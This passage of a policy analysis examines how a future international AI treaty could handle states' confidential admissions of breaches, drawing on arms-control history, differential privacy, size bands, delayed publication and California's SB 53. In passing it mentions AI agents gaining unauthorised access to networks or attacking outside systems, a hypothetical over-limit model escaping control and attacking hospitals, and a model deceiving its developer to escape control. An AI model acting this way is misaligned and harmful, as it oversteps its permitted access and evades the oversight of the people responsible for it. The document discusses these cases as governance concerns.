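Under an AI treaty, the state best placed to exploit an admission is the confessing state's main competitor in AI. That competitor is unlikely to sign a treaty that excludes it from the body that hears about breaches. A confidential channel may therefore keep the news from the press and from a hundred governments with no large AI programme, but still deliver it to the competitor the confessing state is worried about.

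How much this matters depends on where the strategic loss comes from. Suppose the main rival accounts for 4 of the loss of 5 in the earlier examples, and everyone else accounts for 1. With a 0.3 chance of detection, a state that reports to a body without the rival would accept a penalty of up to 3.5. If the rival sits on the body, the state would accept at most 0.5.

Confidentiality helps somewhat even when the rival reads the report. A president who learns of a breach in private can demand a correction and wait for it, without the pressure to retaliate that would come if voters found out at the same time. Other states don't hear of the breach, so it gives them no reason to conclude that the leading parties have given up on the limits. The confessing government also avoids embarrassment at home, the prospect of which seems to have delayed the Soviet admission about Krasnoyarsk.

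### Four possible recipients

| Recipient | Who learns the details | Who can act on them | How they could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival alone | One government | The rival, by its own means | The rival publishes them when that suits it |
| A secretariat | A few international officials | Nobody, until the officials refer the case to governments | Officials who still serve their home state, or a break-in |
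| A small committee | Perhaps ten governments | The committee, if the treaty lets it grant leniency | A member tells an ally or the press |
| All parties in closed session | Every government | The parties together | Almost any delegation |

Reporting to the rival alone is quick and involves the fewest people, but it lets the rival decide how long the admission stays confidential. The rival can publish the report when it wants support for sanctions or an excuse for exceeding the treaty's limit too. If each side has confessed something to the other, both have a reason to keep quiet, but the first state to confess doesn't have that protection.

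A secretariat can compare the report with chip registers and electricity records before any government sees it. It seldom has the authority to excuse a breach, though, so it must eventually involve governments. Its officials also come from member states. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN body that inspected Iraq, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Because a secretariat keeps every state's admissions in one archive, a rival's hackers could get all of them by breaking into it.

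The Montreal Protocol's committee of ten shows how a small group can handle such admissions. Its members must protect whatever they receive in confidence and leave it out of the committee's report, which anyone may request. A party involved in a case can't help write the recommendations on it. That rule prevents a state from judging itself, but it wouldn't stop the confessing state's main rival from reading the file. An AI treaty could exclude the rival from the case as well, but the rival would probably object, and its allies on the committee might pass it the information anyway.

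A closed session of all parties offers little confidentiality. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends restricted reports on Iran's nuclear programme to a board of 35 states, and news agencies have routinely obtained them within hours.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of governments that receive the admission. If each government has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent for ten governments and 87 percent for a hundred. At half a percent each, the figures are 5 and 39 percent. These rates are invented, and real leaks are not independent, since delegations leak most when a subject is in the news. Still, a treaty with many members can keep an admission confidential only if each member is very unlikely to leak it.

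If the rival has to read the admission, sending it to a small committee that includes the rival seems better than sending it to the rival alone. Once the rival has read it, most of the strategic loss has occurred, and telling nine more governments with no AI programme of their own adds little. Those governments also serve as witnesses if the rival later misrepresents what the state admitted. The case for telling only the rival is stronger when a leak to the public would be especially harmful, for example if the report names a military site that terrorists could attack.

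### What confidentiality draws out of states

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have done the main research on whether secrecy persuades governments to share sensitive information. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, they describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a state would gain by revealing information about whether somebody is keeping to the rules, but would suffer if everyone learned it. They call the gains incrimination benefits, which include clearing one's own name as well as exposing someone else. The harms, called adaptation costs, arise when others change their behaviour in response to the information.

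During the wars in Yugoslavia in the 1990s, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders then sent people back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. The United States also had intelligence on the atrocities but was reluctant to give it to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. After the tribunal introduced procedures to protect confidential material, including more closed hearings, American officials handed over important intelligence that helped prosecutors indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević.

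Removing the sensitive parts before publication is a poor substitute for sharing them confidentially, because a claim is hard to believe without its evidence. Carnegie and Carson therefore want international organisations to keep sensitive information secure rather than pass it on to everyone. An organisation with a secure system can receive the evidence, check it and announce only its conclusion.

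Data that Carnegie and Carson collected suggest that almost half of international organisations already have some process for handling confidential information. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, has three levels of classification for sensitive documents about banks. The data don't establish that these processes work.

Their study of nuclear intelligence bears more directly on whether it works. They compiled data on the intelligence that states gave to the IAEA and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. After the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. This supports the theory, but at about the same time the Cold War had ended, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 had given governments new reasons to help the inspectors. It is therefore difficult to isolate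 the effect of better protection.

Most of this research concerns states that expose someone else. Carnegie and Carson allow for the possibility that the informed state is also the violator. In their theory, confidentiality lowers the adaptation costs of a disclosure, but a state that reports its own breach gets no incrimination benefit to set against whatever costs remain. Even perfect confidentiality would therefore give it no reason to admit the breach. The incentive must come from elsewhere, chiefly from leniency and the fear of being caught.

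The other important difference is who could exploit the information. When the United States gives the IAEA intelligence about a hidden reactor, the suspected state could exploit the details, but the agency can keep them from it. When a state admits to a forbidden training run, its main rival could exploit the details, and that rival helps to run the agency. Announcing only the conclusion protects a satellite's secrets quite well, but the conclusion "this state exceeded the limit" already reveals much of what the confessing state wanted to hide.

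Some of the findings should still carry over. States regularly give organisations sensitive information, including data on their banks and chemical plants, when they trust the recipient to protect it. These disclosures mostly concern lawful activity, so they show that states will share secrets but not that they will admit a breach. Carnegie and Carson also describe a trade dispute that began in 1998, when Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry. Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped clear it, even though this made it look guiltier. If a state will accept suspicion to protect commercial secrets that would help its case, it will be at least as protective of damaging AI secrets.

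States also need time to trust a confidential channel. Carnegie and Carson stress that an organisation has to earn a reputation for keeping information safe. A new AI treaty body would have no such reputation when it received its first admission, and one early leak could stop states from making any more. It would be sensible for the body to start with less sensitive material, such as chip registers, so that states can see how it handles that first.

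### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union had the simplest kind of confidential channel, in which each reported only to the other. They set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to discuss compliance with that treaty and the interim agreement on offensive missiles signed the same day. Each side sent a commissioner and advisers, and they met in Geneva at least twice a year. Its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

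The closest historical parallel to this kind of admission may be one the Soviet Union made to the commission in early 1976. The interim agreement allowed it to put new missiles on submarines if it dismantled older launchers on land. By then it should have dismantled 51, and American officials could see that it was late. According to a 1978 State Department report to Congress, they were preparing to raise the matter when the Soviet side acknowledged in the commission that it had not finished dismantling 41 of the launchers. It promised to complete the work by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials before then. It kept both commitments.

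The terms are a good model for an AI treaty. The Soviet Union got no public reprimand, but it had to correct the breach by a fixed date and forgo the related advantage in the meantime. A state that admits to an oversized training run could agree not to start another large run, even a permitted one, until inspectors confirm that it has sealed the forbidden model.

But the circumstances were unusually favourable. American satellites could count the launchers, so the admission revealed almost nothing about Soviet capability. The old missiles had little military value, and it was clear when the work was finished. A forbidden training run is harder to undo, and the rival may not have known about it before the admission.

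More often, the commission led a state to change its conduct without admitting a breach. In 1975 the Americans complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, which the treaty forbade. Soviet representatives denied any breach, but the suspicious activity soon stopped. The Soviet Union objected to shelters that the Americans had placed over missile silos during construction, because the shelters hid the silos from satellites. The United States maintained that the shelters were lawful but later cut their size by about half. Privacy probably made these concessions easier, since neither government had to explain to its public why it had given way.

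This account of the commission's successes comes mainly from an American administration that had an interest in showing that the commission worked, because it wanted the Senate to approve a further arms treaty. We also do not know how the same disputes would have gone in public. The channel was not entirely secure, and the Soviet side complained in the mid-1970s about American press reports on the commission's business.

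Privacy did not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Americans raised it in the commission in 1983, and Soviet representatives repeated Moscow's denial. The two countries were the commission's only members, so no third party could rule on the dispute. The commission could help when both governments wanted to resolve a problem, but it could not make either one admit something it had decided to deny.

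### How the draft treaty handles secrets

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a similar pair of readers, the United States and China, would receive much more information. Everything that the technical body learns goes to both governments, because the plan puts particular weight on each being able to check compliance independently, since each will assume that the other is hiding chips. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information through verification among the plan's disadvantages, but they accept it because they consider an unrestrained race far worse.

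Under this arrangement, the United States and China would each receive the other's admissions directly. Recusing the rival can't solve the problem, because only the confessing state would remain on the two-member council. Scher and colleagues allow the council to add members, who could act as witnesses, but both founding members would still read every admission.

Other states are in a different position. If France admitted to a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, neither superpower would learn much of technical use, since both already have stronger models. France would have more reason to fear pressure from the two governments, which also control the treaty's penalties. It would also not learn of any American or Chinese admission in return. This imbalance may make smaller states reluctant to report, even though their secrets are worth less.

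The related treaty text from If Anyone Builds It has more detailed rules. Under its *Article X*, a division of the new agency collects intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers. The division must take precautions to protect state and commercial secrets, and maintain secure, confidential channels that people can also use anonymously. Anonymity helps an engineer who reports an undeclared data centre, but not a confessing state, which has to identify itself to receive leniency.

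The same article is meant to limit what inspectors reveal. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team's members, and the inspectors may pass to the fifteen-member council only what is "pertinent to the treaty". This would keep out the layout of a building, the names of its customers and any unrelated military work. But the size of a forbidden run, the chips used for it and the purpose of the model are all pertinent, so the rule, read literally, would not protect the information that causes the strategic loss.

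A narrower definition of what the council needs to know about an admitted breach would help. It could cover only which limit the state exceeded, whether the activity has stopped and what will happen to the model. Inspectors could keep the dates, location and training methods to themselves unless they suspect that the report is false. How much a body can withhold from the rival is a larger question about trusted intermediaries, but even an ordinary committee doesn't need every detail that its inspectors see.

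*Article X* also protects whistleblowers' identities more strictly than state secrets. It treats unauthorised disclosure of an identity as a treaty violation but requires only precautions for state secrets. Negotiators could extend the stricter rule to admissions. They could also require a record of everyone who opens the file and give each government a slightly different copy, so that a leak could be traced. These measures deter leaks to the press, but they don't stop a government that reads the file lawfully from using it to plan its own next training run.

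### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a confidential channel for AI, but it is for incidents, not for admitting treaty breaches. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The United States later committed to an incident channel in a White House fact sheet on Xi's state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

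Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the fact sheet, which provides for a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", with another meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

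The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed the channel again in prepared remarks on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he described an agreement between the two sides to set up a direct route for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

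The Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen summit are more general. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI to prevent safety risks, according to Xinhua's version, relayed in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The Chinese summary also promised greater cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither account describes an incident channel or what China would report through one. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

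The channel does not appear to be operating yet. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff it and what would follow an alert. The reports from Shenzhen don't include either detail. The two governments may have settled more in private, but a treaty designer can't learn much from undisclosed arrangements.

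Even a working channel would carry warnings rather than admissions. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government could warn of either incident without having broken any agreement, because no treaty limits the training or deployment of the system involved. A state could also complete a training run far above a future limit without causing any incident.

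States also have different motives for warning of an incident and admitting a breach. A government whose AI agent is attacking foreign networks wants the other state to know that the attack is an accident, because that state might otherwise retaliate. The other state needs the warning to protect itself and will probably notice the attack anyway. Admitting an oversized training run may tell a rival something it would never have discovered, and does less to prevent an immediate crisis. So we should expect states to send incident warnings more readily than admissions, and heavy use of the new channel would be only weak evidence that they would also admit breaches.

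If a treaty came into force, a warning about a dangerous model could also reveal a breach. Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times the limit in the earlier examples, escaped its developer's control and began attacking hospitals abroad. A useful warning would describe what the model could do, and a technically competent rival might infer from this that the training run was illegal. The government might delay the warning to hide the breach. To avoid this, the treaty could bar anyone from citing the warning itself as evidence of a breach, and let the state keep its right to leniency if it files a full admission within, say, thirty days.

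The channel still offers practical lessons. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes major companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Admitting a treaty breach needs the same groundwork. Triolo also expected that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

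Channels between rivals can fail when relations are at their worst. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post. If an AI treaty relied on such a link, an unrelated quarrel could leave a state with nowhere to send an admission. A secretariat that accepts reports at any time, or a commission that meets on a fixed schedule, would be less vulnerable.

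### Whether secrecy lets breaches stand

Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, complained in 1985 that the Standing Consultative Commission had become an "Orwellian memory-hole" for American concerns about Soviet violations. He was unfair to its work in the 1970s, but he had a point about Krasnoyarsk. A government that has raised a breach in private can convince itself that it is dealing with the problem, while the violator can prolong the discussion for years.

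The danger would be greater under an AI treaty, because two leading states could each find it convenient to overlook the other's breaches. China might accept an American training run above the limit in return for American silence about one of its own. The other parties would have given up their own large training runs on the understanding that everyone else had too, and they would have no chance to object. They would also share the consequences if one of the forbidden systems proved uncontrollable.

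Whether a confidential channel helps depends partly on what the state would have done without it. If the state would have said nothing, a secret confession takes no information away from the other parties, and its recipient can now demand a correction. But if the state would have confessed publicly, confidentiality leaves the other parties worse off. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest where detection is unlikely and disclosure would cause a large strategic loss. It is weak where the breach is already partly known, as it was at Krasnoyarsk.

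A deadline could limit the room for tolerating a confessed breach. If the state did not correct the breach within a fixed time, the treaty body would automatically publish the state's name, the limit it exceeded and the fact that the breach continues. Publication must not require a vote, because under the draft by Scher and colleagues either council member could block it. The draft already lets the Director-General act alone in an emergency, so letting the Director-General publish overdue cases would fit its design.

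The deadline has to allow enough time to correct the breach. A developer can halt a training run almost at once, but moving 10,000 undeclared chips into a monitored facility could take weeks. Inspectors should decide whether the state has complied, and representatives of several other governments should be present. Otherwise, two states that wanted to protect each other could declare the matter closed.

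The threat of publication might discourage some admissions, though probably not many by states that intend to comply. Suppose a state loses 4 by confessing to a body that includes its rival, and 5 if the admission is made public because the state misses the deadline. If it has a one-in-five chance of missing the deadline by its own estimate, its expected loss rises only from 4 to 4.2. A state that plans to keep the forbidden model faces a near-certain loss of 5 and may well stay silent, but the other parties have little reason to offer it confidentiality.

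Publication alone may not end a breach. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar in January 1984, and the Soviet government took more than five years to admit the violation. The American refusal to conclude a new arms treaty probably mattered more than the publicity. A state that misses the deadline should therefore also lose its leniency, so that it risks more than its reputation.

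Some breaches can't wait for a deadline. If somebody has stolen the forbidden model, or it is already operating outside its developer's control, other governments need to protect their networks immediately. The treaty should require an incident warning to every party that may be in danger, even while the details of the training run remain confidential.

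## Reporting breaches in aggregate, in bands or after a delay

If the main rival will read a state's breach reports, the treaty could limit what they reveal. Reports could combine several states' figures, give only a rough size, use percentages or be published after a delay. Each method has to hide something from the rival and still give the other parties enough information to act on.

### Adding the figures together

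An aggregated report is a published figure that combines several states' reports without naming the states. The simplest kind is a total. For example, the treaty body might announce each quarter that states had reported training runs exceeding the limit by a combined 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If only the United States and China have reported, each can work out the other's exact excess by subtracting its own from the total. For example, if the total is 5 × 10²⁵, a state whose own excess was 1 × 10²⁵ knows that the other's was 4 × 10²⁵. A state that kept to the limit knows that the whole total is its rival's excess.

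Adding more states to the report helps only if they could have contributed much to the total, and few states own enough chips to do so. The table shows what the state with an excess of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP can work out about its main rival. In the second and third rows, the smaller states have so few chips that none could have exceeded the limit by more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

| States reporting | Main rival's excess |
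|---|---|
| Two | Exactly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Three, one of them small | 3.9 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten, eight of them small | 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten, all with plenty of chips | Anything from 0 to 4 × 10²⁵ |

Even if eight small states also report, a state can still work out its rival's figure from the aggregate total to within a factor of 1.25. That uncertainty is small compared with the error in estimating a model's strength from its FLOP total, which can already be tenfold. An aggregate total would protect states if there were ten AI powers, but there are only two.

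Aggregate reporting also hides each state's share mainly from governments that could do little harm with it. A government with no AI programme can't tell how the two leading states divide the 5 × 10²⁵ between them, but either leading state can subtract its own figure to find the other's. When two firms dominate an industry, statistical agencies often withhold a total that would let one firm estimate the other's figure closely. A treaty body that followed this practice would have to withhold its total whenever a leading state reported a large breach, which is when the other parties most need to know.

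### Adding random noise

Differential privacy is a more rigorous way to publish totals. Whoever computes the figure adds a random amount to it, large enough that including or leaving out any one report barely changes the chance of any particular published result. Companies and government agencies already use it for statistics about people. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, give the standard definition, which in its simplest form is

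P(result with the report) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the report)

The same must hold with the two sides exchanged. A smaller value of the privacy setting, ε, means more noise and stronger protection. When ε is 1, one report can make any published result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

Kazan and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with employees who answer yes or no when asked whether their manager supports them. The manager sees only a noisy count but may know how everyone except one person answered. If the manager initially thought that person equally likely to answer yes or no, a setting of 0.1 keeps the manager's estimate of the chance of a yes between 48 and 52 percent after the count appears. A rival that knows its own report and can guess the small states' reports is in a similar position, so the guarantee still protects the remaining state's report, which a plain total would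 expose.

A common method draws the noise from a distribution centred on zero and sets the noise's average size to the largest change one report could make to the result, divided by ε. To hide any single excess of up to 10²⁶ FLOP with ε set to 1, the noise must have an average size of 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the total of 5 × 10²⁵ in the example. The published total would then be negative about 30 percent of the time. If no state had breached the limit, it would still be 5 × 10²⁵ or more about 30 percent of the time.

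Less noise would leave the large breaches exposed. *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) uses a version of the guarantee in which moving the true value by a distance R can change the odds of a published result by a factor of at most e^(εR). With noise that averages 10²⁶, an excess of 5 × 10²⁵ rather than none can change the odds by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.6. With noise that averages 10²⁴, which would barely disturb the total, an excess of 4 × 10²⁵ could change them by a factor of up to e⁴⁰, which offers no protection.

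Counting breaches needs much less noise than adding up their sizes, because one more breach changes the count by only 1. Suppose each state may report at most one breach, and a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a particular state has done so. Kazan and colleagues show that after seeing the noisy count, a rival that started with probability p can end no higher than

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε))

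At a setting of 1, this comes to about 40 percent. If the count is low, the estimate can't fall below about 8 percent. The state keeps much of its secret, and the rival learns nothing about the breach's size.

But the noise that protects the state also makes the published count a poor warning, because the 40 percent ceiling applies to every reader who starts from 20 percent, including governments that would like to stop the breach. If they know there has been at most one breach and treat any count above one half as a warning, they will miss a real breach about 30 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about 30 percent of the time when there was none. They could reach 90 percent certainty only if the setting were at least 3.6, and the rival could then reach 90 percent too.

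Differential privacy avoids this conflict in ordinary statistics because readers want to know about the group. A study can show that smoking causes cancer without revealing whether a particular smoker took part. When only two states can commit the breach that matters, the treaty's members want to know what a particular state did.

Reporting the same breach repeatedly can reveal more to a rival. Kazan and colleagues set out the rule that the settings of separate releases add up. If a breach lasts a year and appears in four quarterly counts, each at a setting of 1, the combined setting is 4 and the rival's confidence could rise from 20 to 93 percent. Holding the year's total at 1 would require four times as much noise in each count.

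Noisy counts would suit minor breaches by many states. If sixty of a hundred governments had filed their chip registers late, noise that averages 1 would hardly change the figure, and the treaty body could see, without embarrassing anyone, that the filing rule needed attention.

### Reporting a size band

A report that uses bands names the state that committed the breach but gives only the breach's approximate size. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty might use bands of up to twice the limit, two to ten times, ten to a hundred times, and anything larger. A state that completed a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would report the third band, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

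Reporting only the band conceals a fair amount about hardware. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the band corresponds to between 290,000 and 2.9 million chip-days, whereas an exact figure would have pointed to 870,000. A rival whose intelligence services already expected a run of between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would have that estimate confirmed but learn nothing more about the run's size. The other parties still learn which state exceeded which limit and that the breach was serious, so they can demand an inspection.

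The bands should be narrow at the bottom and wide at the top. A narrow lowest band lets a government show that its overrun was small enough to look like an accident. If a single band ran from the limit to a hundred times the limit, a government reporting a 10 percent overrun would look the same as one that had raced ahead. At the top, a severalfold difference matters less to how the other parties immediately respond, and exact figures would help a competitor more.

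A cautious rival may plan for the top of the reported band. In the example, it would prepare for a run more than three times the real size, so the state might do better to give the exact figure. States near the bottom of a band have the strongest reason to do this. Each time one does, rivals have more reason to suspect that states reporting only a band are near the top of it. This could push more states to disclose and gradually make the bands useless. The treaty could slow this process by asking every state to report only the band unless inspectors need more.

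### Reporting shares of computing power

Reporting a share of a total avoids stating an amount. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose this format for AI companies in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, so that outsiders can see whether a company has moved its computing power away from making AI more capable.

The company would first log everything its chips do. Each entry would record the hours of chip time used and details such as who ran the job, on what type of chip, and with what code, data or model. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent in H100s, and use both AI and human reviewers to sort the work. The reviewers would count anything that helps make AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer. The company would also have to estimate how much of its hardware sat idle.

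The resulting disclosure is a short list of percentages. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, 64 percent of the computing power goes to research and development on capabilities, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to the classifiers that watch for misuse, and 4 percent to other research. Customer use that feeds back into training takes 2 percent, and 7 percent is idle. A company that had slowed down might report 20 percent for capabilities and 51 percent for customers.

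They suggest publishing such figures every two weeks, along with the method, the likely errors and the conversion rates between chips. The company would also describe perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, and Dean and Larsen want it to go through a channel where false statements carry penalties. The format is a proposal, so there is no record yet of how companies or their competitors would respond to it.

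Reporting a breach as a percentage of chip time would conceal little, because a treaty that limits chips has to count them first. Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips and admits that an unauthorised run took 9.7 percent of their time over 90 days. A rival with access to the chip register can multiply these figures to get about 870,000 chip-days, the same result it would have got from the exact FLOP total. Rounding the share to the nearest 5 percent leaves a range of roughly 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is much narrower than the band in the previous example.

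Percentages also make it hard to check limits that the treaty sets in absolute terms. A state that doubles its chips while holding capabilities work at 20 percent doubles the computation it uses for that work. A training run at the draft treaty's ceiling would take only about 0.2 percent of the computation a million chips can do in two weeks, so an admission that gave only a rounded percentage wouldn't show whether the state had exceeded it.

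Reporting shares would work better if the treaty limited the share, for example by capping capabilities work at 20 percent of each state's computing power. A state could then admit to 30 percent without stating the size of any run. Rivals would still estimate the amount of computing power involved from satellite pictures and electricity use, but less exactly than from a register.

### Publishing the admission late

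The fourth method is to publish the full details after they have lost some of their value. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a six-month delay reduces the strategic loss caused by admitting a breach from 5 to 2, while a state that is caught still loses 15 in total. If the penalty for a reported breach is 2 and the chance of detection is 0.3, the state loses 4 by admitting the breach and expects to lose 4.5 by staying silent. It would therefore admit the breach, which it would not do if the details were published immediately.

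Whether a six-month delay is enough depends on what the report contains. If the computation needed for a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of two to six a year, it falls by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 in six months. After six months, a rival could match the model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP using between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On Ho and colleagues' scale, six months of ordinary progress would erase about half the advantage of training with thirty times the permitted computation. Progress since their study may well have been faster. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes striking advances in mathematics and coding within one year.

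These figures assume that everyone else keeps advancing. If the other parties comply with the treaty and stay within 10²⁴ FLOP, progress slows and a forbidden model stays ahead for longer, so publication would have to be delayed for longer to protect the state that trained it.

Hardware secrets last longer than secrets about models. A cluster of 10,000 chips will probably still be there in six months, and by then it could have completed two more training runs of the same size. An admission that names the data centre therefore remains useful to a military planner. Publishing the model's details late and leaving out the location would protect the state better than delay alone.

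When a state reports a breach late, the other parties lose the chance to intervene. An early report can let them stop a training run while the model is still weak, but a report six months later arrives long after the model is finished, when the state may already have used it to help design its successor. Delay also lengthens the lag that, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, determines whether rivals can keep restraining themselves.

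California law gives AI companies 15 days to report a serious incident, but the state may soon shorten that deadline. In November 2026 it released recommendations that would cut the period for critical incidents to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). An incident can be more urgent than a finished training run, but a model still in training is urgent too.

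A state should therefore file a full report at once, and only its publication should be delayed. Dating the report also proves that the state confessed before anyone caught it. Inspectors should act on the report immediately. The delay reduces the strategic loss only if the main rival has to wait for publication, so someone other than the rival has to hold the report until then.

### California's anonymised summaries

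The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, already separates a prompt, detailed report from a later, vaguer one. It became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is a hundred times the training ceiling in the draft treaty.

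A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The reporting form covers the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

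The public can't obtain these reports through records requests, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As CalMatters (2025) pointed out, the public won't learn which models were involved.

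The first summaries are due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of official reports. Nobody can yet say how much they will reveal, or whether anonymity will make companies more willing to report.

They may run into the small-numbers problem immediately. Few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations, and few events qualify. Most of the statute's categories require a death, an injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that critics wanted a lower threshold after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside companies' systems.

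If only one incident qualifies in a year, even a brief description could identify the company to competitors who follow the news. The statute doesn't set a minimum number of incidents for a summary or specify how to anonymise them, so the office will probably protect companies by disclosing less. A wider definition of a reportable incident would make the summaries more informative and the companies harder to identify. The November recommendations call for expanded incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the legislature has not yet acted on them.

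The summaries also serve a different purpose from a treaty warning. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, because governments that regulate AI early may entrench bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. A legislator can learn from an anonymous summary that a certain kind of failure is becoming common, but the official who has to stop a particular failure needs to know where it is. California gives that official the original report.

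### From companies to states

California can give the public a less detailed account because its own officials have the full one and the state can fine a company that withholds it. Countries have no such authority above them, and under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a leading country's main rival would receive the full account.

SB 53's exemptions wouldn't transfer well to a treaty either. The law keeps information out of the summaries if releasing it would harm US national security, which affects a small part of what most companies report. If every party to a treaty had the same exemption, it could cover almost any admission, since governments increasingly treat advanced chips and training runs as matters of national security.

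The Dean and Larsen format depends on an auditor who can examine a company's records. A commercial developer might accept this to gain customers' trust or because the law requires it, but a defence ministry is unlikely to give an outsider records showing who used each chip, for how long and with what data. Even if the published percentages were harmless, the auditor would need those records to check them.

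Companies and states also face different consequences if readers identify them. A company named in a leaked summary may lose customers or face a lawsuit, while a state may face sabotage or a rival that speeds up its own AI development. A reporting format that companies tolerate could therefore reveal too much for states, even if as many states report as companies.

A treaty could still use a yearly summary like California's to learn about its own rules. If most reported overruns came from developers who had miscounted the operations used in post-training, the treaty body could say so without naming anyone and write a clearer counting rule. That requires a reasonable number of reports, most of them about small mistakes. The body could leave the rare large breach out of the summary, as long as the parties who must respond to it had already been told another way.

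## Passing the admission through a trusted intermediary

If a state is to file a full report at once but its rival is to see only part of it, a third party has to hold the rest. A trusted intermediary is a person, body or technical system that receives the details and passes on only an agreed part. It would learn what the state did, check that the breach had ended and give the rival a message whose wording the parties had agreed in advance. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not allow this, because its technical body passes everything to Washington and Beijing. The parties would have to amend that rule or create a separate office.

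The more the agreed message reveals, the more discreet the intermediary has to be. In the earlier example, a state with a 0.3 chance of detection expects to lose 4.5 by staying silent. If the penalty for an admission is 2, the state will come forward only if it expects to lose less than another 2.5 through what its rival learns. Suppose it would lose 1 if the rival learned only the agreed message and 5 if the whole file leaked. It will then come forward if it puts the chance of a leak below 37.5 percent. If it would lose 2 from the message alone, the chance of a leak has to be below about 17 percent.

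### Choosing the message

Suppose again that the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a state has admitted to a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The intermediary could send the rival any of these messages.

| Agreed message | What it reveals | What assurance it gives |
|---|---|---|
| The state exceeded the training limit | A forbidden run of unknown size | An independent body knows about the run, which may still be going |
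| The run was between ten and a hundred times the limit | The run's approximate size | The run was no larger than that |
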